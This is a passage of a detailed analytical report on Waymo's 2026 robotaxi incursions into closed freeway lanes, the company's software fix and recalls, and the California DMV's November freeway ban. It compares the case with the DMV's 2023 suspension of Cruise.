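The two versions also differ on newly built cars. In June, Waymo said these cars operated under "the latest scope of operation", which then excluded freeways. In July, it said they received the latest software release. Waymo had stopped relying on a ban on freeway driving and was again relying on its software to drive safely.

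### What Waymo changed

The new software is meant to recognise freeway work zones better. Poor recognition caused all six Phoenix incursions and may have caused some or all of the seven in the Bay Area. When the cars returned to freeways, Waymo credited "advanced scene recognition" as well as routing, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo did not explain the term, but it suggests software that interprets signs, cones and flashing lights together. That would make sense on a freeway, where cones may be 130 feet apart and a single cone is weak evidence of a closure.

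Waymo also made the cars "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". This change affects how the software scores possible paths. Suppose, using invented figures, that hitting the truck ahead carries a penalty of 100, and that the car has a 5 per cent chance of hitting it if it stays in its lane. Staying then has an expected penalty of 5, so the car crosses the cones if the penalty for crossing them is 3. If Waymo raises that penalty to 10, the car stays in its lane and brakes, unless the chance of a collision rises above 10 per cent.

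A change of this kind slightly increases the risk to people in the traffic lanes to reduce the risk to people working behind the cones. That seems reasonable, because road workers have no car around them, but how reasonable depends on how much each risk changes, and Waymo did not publish any figures. The change also has no effect when a car hasn't recognised the work zone.

A car now slows down if it detects that it may be in a work zone, which gives the software more time to interpret what is ahead. But a false alarm can increase the risk of a rear-end collision, because the driver behind sees no reason for the car to slow in an open freeway lane. The California State Assembly's background paper cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. The research was about intersections, so the share on freeways may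 be different.

The DMV may not hear about such false alarms unless they end in a crash. Its April 2026 rules require companies to report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, but only for vehicles operating under a testing permit, which doesn't cover Waymo's paid service.

The software also improves how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a work zone. That change would have been useful during Elliot Slade's ride. Waymo reported no change in how its cars respond to police on an open stretch of freeway.

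Waymo made two further changes in how it runs the fleet. It introduced measures to "better identify and mitigate potential entry into pre-planned construction zones", which most likely means learning of closures in advance and routing cars around them. Such measures suit cases like those in Phoenix, where the work was scheduled, but are less useful when a crew closes a lane at short notice or the actual closure differs from the schedule.

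The other change makes more remote assistance available once a car has entered a freeway work zone. Waymo did not say whether this meant more staff, faster alerts or a wider range of instructions. The lower speed should make the assistance more effective, because it gives staff more time to respond.

The lower speed, the response to emergency vehicles and the remote assistance mainly matter after a car has already entered a work zone by mistake. Waymo evidently expected that some cars would still do this, and it prepared for it. This was sensible engineering, but it also means that the remedy Waymo described to NHTSA was never guaranteed to prevent further incursions.

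### How did Waymo test the fix?

Waymo did not tell NHTSA how it had tested the new software. The July report contains no test mileage, simulation results, failure rates from before or after the change, or figures for how often the new software slows down for a work zone that isn't there. Waymo probably recreated the 13 incursions in simulation to check whether the new software avoided them, as it had done with other road events before the freeway launch, but the report includes no such test.

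NHTSA's form has no field for test evidence, so the omission is normal and doesn't show that Waymo skipped the tests. In a post dated September, Waymo (2026) said that its driving system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment, and it has published the criteria for that review. But this only describes its process in general and doesn't include a result for the June software.

Waymo also never told NHTSA that it had found the root causes of the incursions, though finding them had been its own condition for lifting the pause. In July, it still described the fault as wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the work zone. The remedy covers both, so it could work even if Waymo wasn't sure which applied to each car. The engineers may instead have known exactly what went wrong in each car, and Waymo may have chosen to publish only the summary.

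Proof from real driving would have been slow to collect. If a car fails at a fraction *p* of the closures it meets, and each failure is independent of the others, its chance of getting past *n* closures in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. If the old software failed at one freeway closure in 1,000 (again an invented figure), Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the new software's rate was lower. In practice it would need more, because failures are not independent when many cars pass the same badly marked ramp.

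During the pause, Waymo's driverless cars encountered work zones only on ordinary streets, where speeds were lower and layouts were different. For freeway closures, Waymo had to rely on simulation, its test track and cars with specialists on board.

Outsiders had some reason to ask for the evidence. The Next Web noted that an earlier software patch had failed to keep Waymo's cars out of flooded roads. It argued that the company was expanding too fast for its software to handle unusual situations, and pointed out that freeway construction is common.

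### Two dates for the return

In its July report, Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. That was nine days after it first installed the new software and four days before it finished, so presumably only updated cars returned at first. Yet Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that the robotaxis were returning to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July, nearly five weeks later.

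The two dates most likely refer to different stages, since "freeway operations" need not involve paying passengers. Waymo probably sent out driverless cars that were empty or carried employees from 25 June, then admitted customers from 29 July. It had taken the same approach, on a longer schedule, before the 2025 launch. Waymo has not said who, if anyone, was in the cars between those dates. A few customers may have had freeway rides earlier, but Waymo's post of 29 July counts against this, because it announced the return of freeway routes for riders as "starting today in Phoenix".

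If this reading is right, Waymo's driverless cars drove on freeways with the new software for about a month before public riders returned. That is better evidence than the nine days the NHTSA report alone would suggest. Waymo did not publish the mileage for that month or the number of closures the cars encountered.

Barmann described the interruption as a "six-week recall" that Waymo was ending. The recall had become public about six weeks earlier, but riders had been without freeway trips for ten weeks.

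Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public gradually. A Waymo spokesperson said the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow Phoenix within days, and the company's support page listed Miami as coming soon. Riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval. Even then, Waymo might send their car another way "for reasons known ahead of time", in wording quoted by Engadget. Austin was not on the list of returning cities, so its public freeway rides must have begun later.

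Waymo said in a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was resuming freeway operations "across its entire service area, including areas with construction". Routing could reduce the number of work zones the cars encountered, but the software still had to handle the rest.

Waymo had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. According to Gizmodo, some riders said on social media that they had switched to Uber and other services while Waymo's cars were off the freeways. In June, Waymo had also started selling a $29.99 monthly subscription to its most frequent riders, who had the most to gain from faster trips. None of this shows that Waymo hurried the fix, and ten weeks was much longer than the "soon" it had promised in a May statement quoted in FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

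### What the regulators did before the return

NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter on 17 June and asked Waymo to check that the agency had the details right. The letter did not approve the remedy, which NHTSA described as still under development. Federal law doesn't require the agency to approve a recall remedy before a company installs it. By the end of June, Waymo had installed the remedy on every affected car that could drive without a specialist, so it would have few repairs left to list in later progress reports.

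That summer, the California Public Utilities Commission was considering a separate request from Waymo, filed in January, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo needed the approval to carry passengers in more of the state and to use the Ojai van. In May, the commission's staff asked for more information about unaccompanied minors and rider safety during disruptions. Waymo replied on 15 May, three days before the Bay Area incursions. The deadline for protesting that reply was 28 May, a week after the freeway pause became public, and nobody filed a protest.

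Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved the plan on 14 August, about two weeks after freeway rides returned. San Diego's transit agency had worried that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff replied that whether a car could drive safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV. They would presumably have given the same answer to a protest about freeway work zones.

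In July, politicians were paying attention to Waymo mostly because its cars had been caught in a traffic jam in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies. Kevin Mullin, who represents San Mateo County in Congress, introduced a bill on how robotaxi companies should communicate with first responders.

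In April, the California DMV announced rules that it said would strengthen its oversight and enforcement (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). But it had apparently not used them to impose the May pause, so Waymo did not need the DMV to lift a restriction. Waymo's permit already covered freeways, and the company probably needed no new permission to return to them.

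The DMV may still have followed the repair informally. The DMV spokesperson who mentioned "corrective actions" to KQED in November did not say whether the department had reviewed them before the cars returned. There is no public record of the DMV or any other regulator testing the June software or approving it for freeway use.

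## New incursions and a police traffic break, October to November 2026

By October 2026, about two months after Waymo resumed carrying riders on freeways, its cars were driving into closed lanes again. According to Rivers's account of Waymo's filing for its November recall over closed freeway lanes (NHTSA number 26E086), the company reported eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none led to a collision or injury.

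The California DMV publicly cited two incidents from the same weeks. Three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changed its software on 6 November, so any incursion after that date is evidence that the change was inadequate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
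| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents, probably including the one near Burlingame |
| Thursday 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| Friday 6 November | Waymo changes its software to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes |
| Friday 6 November | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 |
| Monday 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
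| Wednesday 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

### Eight incidents in 37 days

It isn't clear whether the figure of eight refers to events or cars. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Gizmodo story that counted 11 robotaxis in all. Eight and three make 11, so Waymo was probably counting cars. In that case, three of the eight cars were at the Burlingame closure, and the other five drove into closed lanes elsewhere in those weeks. If Waymo counted Burlingame as one event, there were seven other events.

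The Interstate 280 car may also be among the eight, since the period ends on 6 November, the day of that incident, and Rivers discusses the incident together with the closed-lane recall. But the software also changed that day, and Waymo may have divided its list there for that reason.

The starting date, 1 October, is also ambiguous. Waymo's first autumn incursion may have happened that day, which would mean the cars had gone two months without one. Or Waymo may have reviewed its records from the start of the month and found eight cases. The second explanation seems at least as likely because 1 October begins both a month and a quarter, so the list is weak evidence that August and September had no incursions.

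Neither Rivers nor Wilkins names a city for the other incidents, and Waymo was offering freeway rides in four markets besides the Bay Area. Neither mentions passengers, and some of the cars may have been empty.

Wilkins reports that the incidents involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The sixth generation's involvement was new, because that system had no driverless freeway access at the time of the June recall. It has different cameras and far fewer sensors than the fifth, so if both drove into closed lanes, the older hardware is unlikely to be the main cause. The software they share is a more likely one. But Wilkins doesn't say how many incidents involved each system, and the evidence would be much weaker if only one of the eight cars was sixth-generation than if four were.

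### Three cars near Burlingame

Burlingame lies on the San Francisco Peninsula, just south of the city's airport. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Associated Press that three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and told KQED that the closure was active. In these statements he did not mention the time of day, the cars' speed, the distance between them or any riders. Waymo said publicly only that its recent "encounters" with construction zones on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

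That three cars entered one closure suggests that the same layout of cones misled each of them. Waymo could limit such repeats by detecting the first incursion and routing the rest of the fleet away. Any remote assistance staff who helped the first car would have been well placed to report the problem. Either they didn't do so in time or the cars were too close together for a warning to help, but one can't tell which without the times of entry.

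US 101 was also the freeway where Elliot Slade's car had driven through cones in May, and the resemblance has caused some confusion. In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Barmann (2026) wrote that the DMV had cited "the construction zone video", which apparently involved three cars in Burlingame. But the only construction-zone video he describes is Slade's, which was nearly six months old by then. There is no sign of a public video of the Burlingame cars.

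### The software change and the cars of 9 November

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incursion, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its filing, which Wilkins quotes. Wilkins reports that three more cars then drove into lanes that crews had coned off for construction. Rivers dates these incursions to 9 November.

The two reports very probably describe separate events, although both involve three cars and a construction closure. Groveman dates the Burlingame incursion to 5 November and the Interstate 280 incident to 6 November. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* also gives Friday 6 November for Interstate 280, which supports Groveman's dates. If the reports described the same cars, either the DMV's date or the one in Waymo's filing would have to be wrong by four days. If the error were Waymo's,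 the company would have made its own software change look worse than it was.

Some evidence points the other way. KQED reported on Tuesday 17 November that the Burlingame incursion had happened "last week", which literally means 9 to 15 November. But KQED said the same of the Interstate 280 incident, so it was probably using the phrase loosely. Groveman also did not mention the incursions of 9 November when explaining the ban eight days later. This is a little odd, but they may have happened outside California, where the DMV has no authority.

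If the cars were different, Waymo's last change before the ban did not stop the incursions. But those three cars may not have had the update, and Wilkins doesn't report whether they did. The June software had taken 13 days to reach the whole fleet, so a similar rollout in November would have left many cars without the update after three days.

The word "exposure" suggests that Waymo was trying to have its cars meet fewer closures, for instance by routing them around known roadworks, rather than making them better at interpreting cones. Such a change is quick to make, which would fit a response within a day of Burlingame, though Waymo may have been preparing it since the October incidents. But a car that meets a closure missing from Waymo's data still has to recognise the cones and act on them, and on 9 November three cars apparently failed to do one or the other.

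Five days of data are too few to show whether the change reduced incursions, which is all Waymo had promised. At the earlier rate of eight incursions in 37 days, Waymo could expect about one from 7 to 11 November, and it had three. If incursions happened independently of one another, three or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. But incursions come in clusters, and if all three cars drove into the same closure, the result is even less surprising.

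### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, police cars weave across all the lanes of a freeway to slow or stop the traffic behind them. This opens an empty stretch of road ahead, where officers can remove an obstacle. There are usually no cones or signs, and drivers know to stay back because a patrol car is weaving in front of them.

On 6 November, the Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris. A driverless Waymo reached the held traffic near John Daly Boulevard, at the southern edge of San Francisco, and tried to get around it. According to Potter, the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. One of the patrol cars then swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually rejoined the line of traffic. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that route as well. None of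 the accounts mentions a collision, the car's system generation or whether it had a passenger.

Descriptions of its speed differ. Barmann wrote that the Waymo "tried blasting past" two patrol cars in the fast lane, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, wrote that it sped past traffic and came dangerously close to one of the patrol cars. Potter's account of edging and hesitating sounds much slower. Both could be accurate for different moments, because a car approaching at normal speed looks fast beside traffic that has nearly stopped. Without a measured speed, it is safer to conclude only that the car tried to get through and officers had to stop it.

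Maxwell noticed that the car switched on its turn signal at one point, which suggests that the software was planning an ordinary lane change. It may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake because the road beyond them was open. Barmann asked whether a Waymo recognises police only when their lights are flashing. The software could also have identified the police cars correctly but failed to interpret their weaving as a traffic break. Better recognition would fix only the first fault. Waymo has not said which fault occurred.

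Getting past a traffic break is dangerous because the vehicle can reach the debris at speed, where officers may be on foot. Any driver waiting in line could have done the same, but only by knowingly defying the police, which most people would not do.

Since 1 July, California has required robotaxi companies to staff an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, Maxwell reported. The Highway Patrol told NBC Bay Area that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Potter. A phone line is of little use in this situation, because a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and an officer weaving across a freeway is in no position to make a call. The officers used their own cars, which worked, but they had to steer into the path of a vehicle whose next move they couldn't predict.

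The July rules also let police issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks traffic law. An officer can mark a notice for priority review if the car endangered others, and the company must then report it to the DMV within 24 hours. Potter found no report of a citation for the Interstate 280 incident.

### How the video spread

Someone in the first row of held traffic filmed the Waymo. The local television station ABC7 shared the footage on Tuesday 10 November, four days after the incident. Some later reports mistook the date of the post for the date of the incident, which Maxwell placed on that Tuesday and Barmann placed "early last week". The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell's report was written on 11 November.

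*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) brought the story to the national motoring press when Jalopnik published it on 14 November. Potter reported that the footage had more than 3.3 million views by the morning of 17 November. An Instagram user had captioned it "California Highway Patrol Blockade 1, Waymo 0". A Reddit user quoted by Potter called it an interesting "corner case" that needed more work. The DMV's order became public later on 17 November.

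Many people therefore had this clip in mind when they learned of the ban, and Barmann's report presented the Interstate 280 incident as the reason for it. The DMV cited the incident, but Groveman based the finding of an "imminent hazard" on repeated incursions into construction zones. The public had seen no new footage of those incursions.

### What had changed since the spring

InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted that in spring, Waymo's cars had driven onto closed ramps as well as into closed lanes. The autumn accounts mention only closed lanes, so only the failure seen in the Bay Area in May has clearly returned. The cars may no longer be missing ramp signs as they did in Phoenix, perhaps because of Waymo's measures for planned work zones, but this is a guess because so few of the autumn locations are public.

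Waymo also changed its description of the fault. In its June report to NHTSA, the company blamed both poor recognition and incorrect ranking of hazards. Wilkins quotes the November wording as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That phrase does not mention other hazards, so the June software may have fixed the ranking but not the recognition. "Closed lanes" is also broader than "construction zones", since police and emergency crews close lanes too.

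The fifth-generation cars almost certainly had the June remedy, since Waymo had told NHTSA in July that the rollout was complete. They may have been running a later software version by October, but Waymo probably would not have removed a safety repair. It is less clear whether the sixth-generation cars had the remedy, because the June recall did not cover them. They presumably received the same improvements before Waymo let them onto freeways.

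It is unclear whether the remedy made incursions rarer. Waymo reported 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown by about 16 per cent between the two recalls, so the daily rate per car fell by roughly 30 per cent, but with counts this low that difference could easily be chance. A fair comparison would divide the incursions by the number of freeway closures the cars met, which Waymo has not published for either period. The cars may have met many more closures in the autumn and handled a larger share of them correctly.

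It is also possible that the remedy worked by slowing the cars after they entered. Neither Groveman nor the accounts of Waymo's filing give the cars' speeds in the autumn closures. A car that moved slowly behind the cones would have endangered workers much less than one that sped up, as Slade said his did in May.

Waymo and the DMV had not previously disclosed a freeway failure in which a car tried to pass a traffic break. Slade's car had also failed to respond to the police, but it was inside a work zone. Waymo's June improvement in responding to emergency vehicles applied only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone, and there was none on Interstate 280.

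## The DMV's order of 11 November 2026

On Wednesday 11 November, five days after the Interstate 280 incident, the DMV added a restriction on freeway driving to Waymo's deployment permit, as Potter reported. Most public information about the order comes from statements that the DMV and its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, gave to reporters on 17 November. These cover the order's scope and main reasons but not its full wording.

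### What Waymo may no longer do

The order covers every freeway in California, although both incidents the DMV cited happened in the Bay Area. Waymo may not run a car on a freeway without a person in the driver's seat, whether to carry riders or to test. It may still run driverless cars on ordinary streets, including those with roadworks.

KQED reported that the order bars testing as well as deployment. Driverless trips that carry only employees count as testing and require a separate permit from the DMV. In its January filing with the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo referred to DMV-approved domains for both driverless testing and deployment. If the DMV had restricted only deployment, Waymo could have kept sending employees onto freeways in driverless cars, as it probably did in June and July before riders returned.

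The order almost certainly allows freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel, although KQED's wording, taken literally, would rule them out. The DMV's finding concerned only "driverless freeway operations", and Waymo said on 17 November that it would continue those tests. Waymo probably can't get around the ban by putting specialists in its robotaxis and selling freeway rides, because members of the public may ride in a test car only if the company takes no payment.

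### The DMV's reasons

Groveman told KQED that the hazard came from "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. He added that the latest incidents occurred after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

The strongest part of this reasoning is that Waymo's earlier fix failed. In the spring, Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed its software and resumed, but by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again. Waymo probably imposed the earlier restrictions itself, but that matters little here. If the DMV had accepted another voluntary pause, it would have relied a second time on Waymo's judgement of when the cars were ready.

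The DMV should also have known in detail what Waymo had promised. Its deployment rules, adopted in April, require companies to send it a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it, so in June the department should have received Waymo's account of the 13 spring incursions.

The DMV may have known less about what happened in October. The rules require prompt reports of crashes and of police notices of noncompliance, but set no such deadline for an incursion that leads to neither. The DMV can demand information about any incident, including video and the software version, and can shorten the deadline for a response if it suspects an imminent hazard. It can base a demand on a credible report on a public platform, so the Interstate 280 video would have been enough. Groveman did not say whether the department had demanded information.

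The traffic break played a smaller part in the order. Groveman said it "also contributed", but the hazard finding concerned construction zones, and there was none on Interstate 280. One car's attempt to pass the police, which officers stopped without a collision, would probably not have led to a statewide ban by itself, but it seems to have affected what Waymo must now prove.

### What "imminent hazard" means

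The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury", or the worsening of one, may occur unless the company restricts or stops operations before an investigation of the risk can finish. The same definition applies to the deployment rules.

"Imminent" here means within the time an investigation would take, which could be weeks or months. Nobody needs to have been hurt already, but the department has to judge how likely a severe injury would be if the cars kept driving during that time.

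A rough calculation shows what that judgement depends on. At the autumn rate of 11 incursions in 40 days, an investigation of 60 days would see about 16 more nationwide, or 11 in California if incursions are spread in the same way as the cars in Waymo's freeway markets. If each one has a chance *q* of severely injuring someone, and they are independent, the chance of at least one severe injury is

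1 − (1 − *q*)¹¹.

This is about 10 per cent if *q* is 1 per cent, and 43 per cent if *q* is 5 per cent. Both values of *q* are invented, and the rules give no numerical threshold for "substantial".

The absence of injuries in the autumn is weak evidence that *q* is small. Even if *q* were 20 per cent, there would be about a one in 12 chance of 11 incursions in a row without a severe injury. The cars' unpublished speeds behind the cones would be more informative. If the cars had slowed down, Waymo could make a good case against the finding. The finding is reasonable on the public evidence, though a more cautious regulator might have wanted those speeds first.

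### The rule behind the order

The DMV's published statements don't cite a section of the rules, but the phrase "imminent hazard" points to either section 228.22, which allows an immediate restriction on a deployment permit, or section 228.24, which allows an immediate restriction, suspension or revocation. Section 228.24 fits the order better because it refers to deployment. Section 228.22 concerns permits for public service but refers to a hazard from "testing", apparently by mistake. A company can contest an immediate restriction in the same way under either section, so the difference matters little in practice.

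Under the testing rules, the DMV "shall immediately" suspend, revoke or restrict a driverless testing permit if the tests pose an imminent hazard. This requirement probably explains why the order stopped driverless tests as well as paid rides.

Without an imminent hazard, the DMV would normally have had to give 30 days' written notice. It could then have relied on a broader ground, an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that the rules don't define this term and described the DMV's discretion over permits as substantial. But if the DMV had sent notice on 11 November, Waymo's cars could have stayed on the freeways until at least 11 December.

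An open federal recall of the automated driving system is another ground for immediate action. It could have applied in June, when the cars were already off the freeways. By November, Waymo had finished installing the June remedy and had not yet filed its new recalls, so it is doubtful that this ground would have applied.

### Why ban freeways rather than suspend the permit?

The DMV had gained the power to restrict a permit, a milder response than taking every driverless car off the road, only six months earlier. The previous rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, had no such option. The marked-up text of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* shows that the same revision raised the standard for acting at once. The department could previously do so if it judged a company's vehicles "not safe for the public's operation".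 It now has to establish an "imminent hazard", which requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury.

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet and restrict when, where, on what types of road and in what weather its cars drive. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the cars. In its April announcement, the DMV mentioned speed limits as well.

Most of these measures would have suited the problem poorly. A smaller fleet would have had fewer incursions, but each would have been just as dangerous. A lower speed limit would have put slow cars among fast traffic. A ban at night would have avoided many closures, but crews also work by day. Limiting the order to the Bay Area would have made sense only if the fault were local, but Waymo's cars in Los Angeles ran the same software. Barring the cars from freeways removed the whole hazard that the DMV had identified and still let Waymo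 use most of the road network.

The order is arguably still too broad, since Waymo's cars probably get past most freeway closures safely. The DMV could have let them use freeways with no scheduled work, but that would have depended on accurate closure data, and three cars had driven into coned-off lanes after Waymo changed its software to reduce exposure to closures.

### How Waymo could contest the order

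A company under an immediate restriction has five days from receiving the order to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, and the DMV had to hold any hearing by 7 December at the latest. These dates assume calendar days, which seems right because the rules specify "business days" elsewhere.

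The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints someone on the department's staff to do so. The hearing covers only whether the grounds listed in section 228.24 apply, so Waymo could argue that its cars posed no imminent hazard, but lost revenue or inconvenience to riders would not help its case. Until the DMV changed the rules in April, a company also had to show why its suspension should not continue. That change may have slightly helped Waymo. After a hearing, Waymo could ask a court to review the decision.

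In its statement of 17 November, Waymo did not mention a hearing and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. This is probably a better strategy than seeking a hearing, because winning one would restore the permit but would not fix the cars, and Waymo also needs the DMV's approval to add a city or a vehicle in California.

### What Waymo must show

The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with Waymo's data on the repair, but the rules set no standard the data must meet and no deadline for the DMV to respond. Potter reported that the department had given no timeline.

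The condition is broader than the finding. According to Paoletto, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. Potter lists construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Cars that reliably recognised traffic cones but still tried to overtake police during a traffic break would not meet the condition in either version.

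Groveman also said that Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action. A description of new software was enough for Waymo's federal recall report in June, but it is unlikely to satisfy the DMV now. The department would want to know why each car entered a closed lane and why the June software did not prevent it. Waymo could then replay the incursions in simulation with the new software. That would help but would not be enough, because software that handles the known cases can still fail at the next unusual layout.

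Supervised driving on real freeways would be better evidence, and Waymo can still collect it. To show that its cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to drive them through about 3,000 different closures without a failure. If California's freeways had 100 separate closures a night (an invented figure), this would take at least a month.

Specialists complicate the count because they take over before anyone can see whether the car would have corrected itself. Waymo can simulate what would have happened, but the testing rules require a monthly report of every takeover in response to a relevant system failure, whatever the simulation predicts. The rules list "construction" as one of the causes.

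The duty to report hard braking should also help, because it covers test cars and applies even when the software recognised no object. Since the order, Waymo can drive on California's freeways in automated mode only with a specialist, presumably under its testing permit. The DMV should therefore be able to see whether new software avoids closures but brakes for work zones that aren't there.

Traffic breaks are too rare for Waymo to wait for them. It would probably have to stage some, ideally with Highway Patrol officers driving the patrol cars, and vary the number of lanes, the weaving and the lights.

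The DMV could also replace the order with a narrower restriction, such as limiting freeway driving to part of the fleet in daytime, and relax it as results come in. A company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit has to submit an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and drive at least 25,000 test miles. The rules don't clearly require this for lifting a restriction, but the DMV could reasonably ask for similar evidence.

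### Six days before the public knew

The order took effect on 11 November, and the DMV disclosed it by email on 17 November. In the six days between, millions of people watched the Interstate 280 video, and motoring sites wrote about it without mentioning that the car could no longer legally drive there. The only change riders in California could have noticed was longer trips.

The DMV does not appear to have broken its own rules by waiting. It must give public notice before it approves driverless cars for deployment, but the sections on restrictions do not require similar notice. They do require the company to tell the owners of affected cars about the restriction and the reason for it. Waymo owns its cars, so this requirement did not inform anyone outside the company.

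Groveman gave no reason for the delay in his published remarks. The department disclosed the order the day after the probable deadline for requesting a hearing, so it may have been waiting for that deadline to pass. It may also have had no plan to announce the order until reporters asked about the video. The order was dated Veterans Day, a public holiday, which explains at most one day of the delay.

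The silence did not endanger anyone on California's freeways, because the ban was already in force. But Waymo used the same software in Arizona, Texas and Florida, and officials and road crews there had good reason to want to know at once that the DMV had concluded it was hazardous enough to require emergency action.

### Cruise in October 2023

The closest precedent is the DMV's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits and announced the decision the same day.

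The DMV took 22 days to act against Cruise after a severe injury, and six days to act against Waymo after the Burlingame incursion, in which nobody was hurt. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Waymo's incursions had begun in April. It also makes sense for a regulator to act sooner when a milder measure is available. The Cruise suspension covered all driverless operation on every road in the state, leaving Cruise able to test only with a driver. Even if the 2023 rules had allowed the DMV to limit Cruise by type of road, doing so would not have helped much, because Cruise's car had dragged the woman on a city street.

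Candour was central to the Cruise case. The DMV found the company's cars unsafe and also accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in a January 2024 report commissioned by Cruise, found that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a faulty connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. Later that year, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA.

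In its published statements, the DMV has not accused Waymo of misrepresentation. Misrepresentation is a separate ground for immediate action, so the department could have cited it in November if it had evidence. Waymo has told the public little about the incursions, but that is different from misleading a regulator.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension and never restarted its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In its 2026 background paper, the California State Assembly listed Cruise as the only company that had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Waymo kept its permits and so still earns money on city streets, which lets it spend much longer on a repair than Cruise could.

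## Waymo's nationwide pause and the recalls of 19 November

On 11 November, the day the DMV's order took effect, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all five markets that had them: Phoenix, Austin, Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo itself chose to extend the halt to its cars in other states, roughly a third of those in its freeway markets. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, described the national pause as voluntary.

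### What stopped and what continued

A Waymo spokesperson said the company had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides" wherever it offered them, according to ABC News. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and the spokesperson did not say how long the restriction would last. Hogan wrote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* on 21 November that Waymo had suspended freeway driving "on Wednesday", which would mean 18 November. That date must be wrong, because ABC News had reported the pause on 17 November and said it began on 11 November.

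Service on ordinary streets continued everywhere. Sataua cites Waymo's figure of more than half a million street rides a week. The true number was probably much higher, since Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, with about half its fleet there.

ABC News wrote under its headline that California banned the cars from "state highways", but the order covers only freeways. Many state highways are ordinary roads with traffic lights. Driverless Waymos are still allowed on El Camino Real, for example, which is State Route 82 and runs down the San Francisco Peninsula roughly parallel to US 101.

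Waymo's statement mentioned only "commercial freeway rides", but its robotaxis also drive empty between customers and sometimes carry employees. The DMV's order stopped both kinds of trip on California's freeways. Waymo's statement, read literally, did not rule them out in Arizona, Texas or Florida, although Sataua's report describes a wider halt to "driverless freeway operations". The recall of 19 November removed most of the doubt. Rivers reports that Waymo's interim measure was to stop its robotaxis from using freeways at all. If the earlier pause did leave out these trips, it probably did so for no more than eight days.

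### Waymo's account of the incidents

Waymo's main public defence was that its "recent freeway construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV has not disputed this. That statement covered only one freeway. According to Claims Journal, Waymo said on 20 November that there were also no reports of collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane events behind its new recall. Waymo did not say in either statement how fast the cars were going or how close they came to workers.

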